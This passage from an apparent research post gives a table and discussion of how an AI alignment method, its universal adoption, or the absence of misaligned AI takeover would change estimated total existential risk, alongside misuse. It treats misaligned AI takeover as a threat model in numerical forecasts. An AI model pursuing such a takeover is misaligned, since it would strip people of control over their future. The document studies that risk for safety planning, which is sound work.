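|---|---|---|---|
| A: a method exists | 88% | 93% | 81% |
| B: every frontier developer uses it | 79% | 89% | 64% |
| C: no misaligned takeover | 67% | 78% | 50% |

Total risk falls in every case, but only slightly under A. If the other dangers don't change, it goes from 46% to about 41%, and misaligned takeover still accounts for about 14 of those 41 points. Much of the remaining risk under A is therefore a problem of adoption, which cheaper methods or binding rules could reduce without further progress on elicitation.

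The results in the bottom row depend heavily on Christiano's view that a great deal can go wrong without a takeover. Someone who accepted the mean answers from the 2020 survey and put the total risk at 10% would get 54% instead of 67% under C with the other dangers unchanged. Someone who thought the world was very robust would get an even lower figure.

In this example, C would leave the total risk unchanged only if misuse grew to about two and a half times its original level. Honesty alone seems unlikely to cause that large an increase, though it is easier to imagine if people reach C by making systems more obedient to their operators.
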